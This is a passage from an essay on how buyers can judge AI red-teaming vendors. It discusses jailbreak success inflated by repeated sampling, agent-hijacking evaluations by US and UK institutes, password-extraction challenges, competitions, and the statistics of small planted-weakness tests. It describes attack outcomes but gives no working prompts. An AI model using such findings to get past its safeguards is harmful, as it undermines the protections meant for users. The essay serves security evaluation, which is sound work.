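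Repeated attempts can also make an ordinary attack seem more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method got 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the other got a single response. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment on Llama 2, an older model, they sent unaltered harmful requests 50 times each with the model's randomness turned up. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. This is close to the 88% that another study reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, although the two studies used different judges.

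Real attackers can repeat an attack, so a vendor is right to do the same as long as it reports the number of tries. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* describes a US government test in which repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance on each independent try, two tries would have reached 82% and five would have reached over 98%. The smaller rise suggests that some attacks worked nearly every time and others almost never. If so, more repetition would add little, and a red team would do better to change its approach.

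Random failures also make it harder to mark a report as a false alarm. If a buyer tries a reported attack ten times and it never works, the report may still be correct, because an attack with a 5% success rate fails ten times in a row more often than not. The vendor should therefore supply the full conversation, the model version and settings, and the number of tries and successes. OWASP's guide recommends logs that let a customer replay a multi-step attack.

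The target may change during testing. NIST never alters a Juliet case, but a chatbot that relies on another company's model can behave differently after an update or stop working when that company withdraws the model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 while Dawson and colleagues were still testing it as an attacker, which left them with about five attempts per challenge instead of ten. A buyer who wants to compare vendors over several months needs a model it can host and keep unchanged.

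### Twenty planted weaknesses are too few

A private test of an AI red team will probably be small, since someone has to plant each weakness and confirm that it works. If a vendor finds 17 of 20 weaknesses, its score is 85%, but a 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 62% to 97%. The OWASP Benchmark has 2,740 cases, including 1,415 flaws. If a tool found 85% of those flaws, the interval would be only about 83% to 87%, assuming the flaws were independent, though many are not.

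Small tests are even worse for comparing vendors. Suppose a rival finds 12 of the same 20 weaknesses, all of them among the first vendor's 17. The vendors then differ on only five weaknesses. If they were equally good, all five differences would favor the same vendor one time in 16, so the gap could be luck. A buyer would need about 200 independent weaknesses to measure a detection rate near 85% to within five percentage points.

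The same limit applies to decoys. A vendor that raises no false alarms on ten safe systems could still have a false positive rate of up to about 26%. A small test can identify a very bad vendor, but a buyer should not use it to choose between two vendors that both did fairly well.

### What no answer key contains

Many people in the field would object to grading red teams by planted weaknesses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that red-teaming often serves to prove that a failure is possible and to raise problems nobody had thought of, without measuring anything. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) rejects the idea that the goal is to capture as many flags as possible, and describes red-teaming as a collaboration that also needs policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the system's field. An answer key cannot list a problem that its author did not imagine, so a red team that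 found a new kind of failure would get no credit for its most valuable work.

There is good evidence that developing new attacks matters. NIST reports that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. When CAISI worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for the new version, the success rate rose sharply. A vendor using only the old attacks would have given the model a good report. *AI red teaming design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that a red team's choice of tools limits what it can find, just as lockpicks can test a bank's doors but not whether its staff can be tricked.

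Still, a known-answer test can expose poor work. When NIST planted flaws in Wireshark, three tools found nothing. If an AI red team cannot make a chatbot reveal a password that many amateurs have extracted, the buyer has little reason to trust it with subtler problems. As with scanners, a bad result is more informative than a good one. The buyer can also have an expert judge any findings that are not on the list of known vulnerabilities and report them separately, so that they count without distorting recall.

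Competitions can grade attackers without an answer key. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a contest with the UK AI Security Institute and ranked participants by how many different ways they broke real AI agents. Five people tied for first place with 924 breaks each, so speed decided the order. The tie probably means they had achieved every break on offer, so the contest could no longer separate them by skill. Competitions also measure individuals working for prizes, and a company that employs a winner may assign someone else to a customer's test.

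### Safeguards tried and proposed

Researchers and contest organizers have tried most of the obvious safeguards, but mainly on research systems, AI models and defences. Apart from OWASP's criteria, there is little public sign of their use in grading commercial red-team services:

| Safeguard | Where people have tried it | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the answers | Liang and colleagues withheld all descriptions of the flaws | a private set of targets for commercial vendors |
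| A separate check of success | Liang and colleagues' outside program; AIRTBench's flags | the same check on a vendor's reports to customers |
| Repeated attempts | ten per challenge for most models in AIRTBench | equal, published numbers of tries for each vendor |
| Safe cases | ordinary users in Gandalf; SecureBot | a false positive rate for each vendor |
| Independent control | government institutes helped to design company-run contests | a test run by an organization that sells no security products |
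| Comparison with real flaws | Carlini and colleagues' exercises and real defences | checking vendors' scores against later incidents |

Even organizers who have tried for independence have achieved it only in part. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a Gray Swan contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. The UK and US government institutes helped design it, but so did OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls such contests a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack, which is a different purpose from helping a buyer choose a red team.

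*AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents resist attacks that arrive through connected business software, shows one way to limit tuning to the test. Its makers published their code and a defensive model but arranged the release to protect the benchmark's scientific value, and they review every submission before it runs. An organization grading red teams could similarly test them on hidden targets and publish only the scores. It would have to replace the targets regularly, because vendors would learn something about them by taking the test.

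Until somebody sets that up, a buyer can run a modest version. It could copy its chatbot, restore some weaknesses it has already fixed, add safe twins like the refund tool above, and ask each vendor to test the copy. As with scanners, the buyer's own past mistakes make better tests than invented ones. A vendor that knows about the test may assign its best people to it, so the buyer would learn more by including the copy in an ordinary engagement, if the contract allows it.
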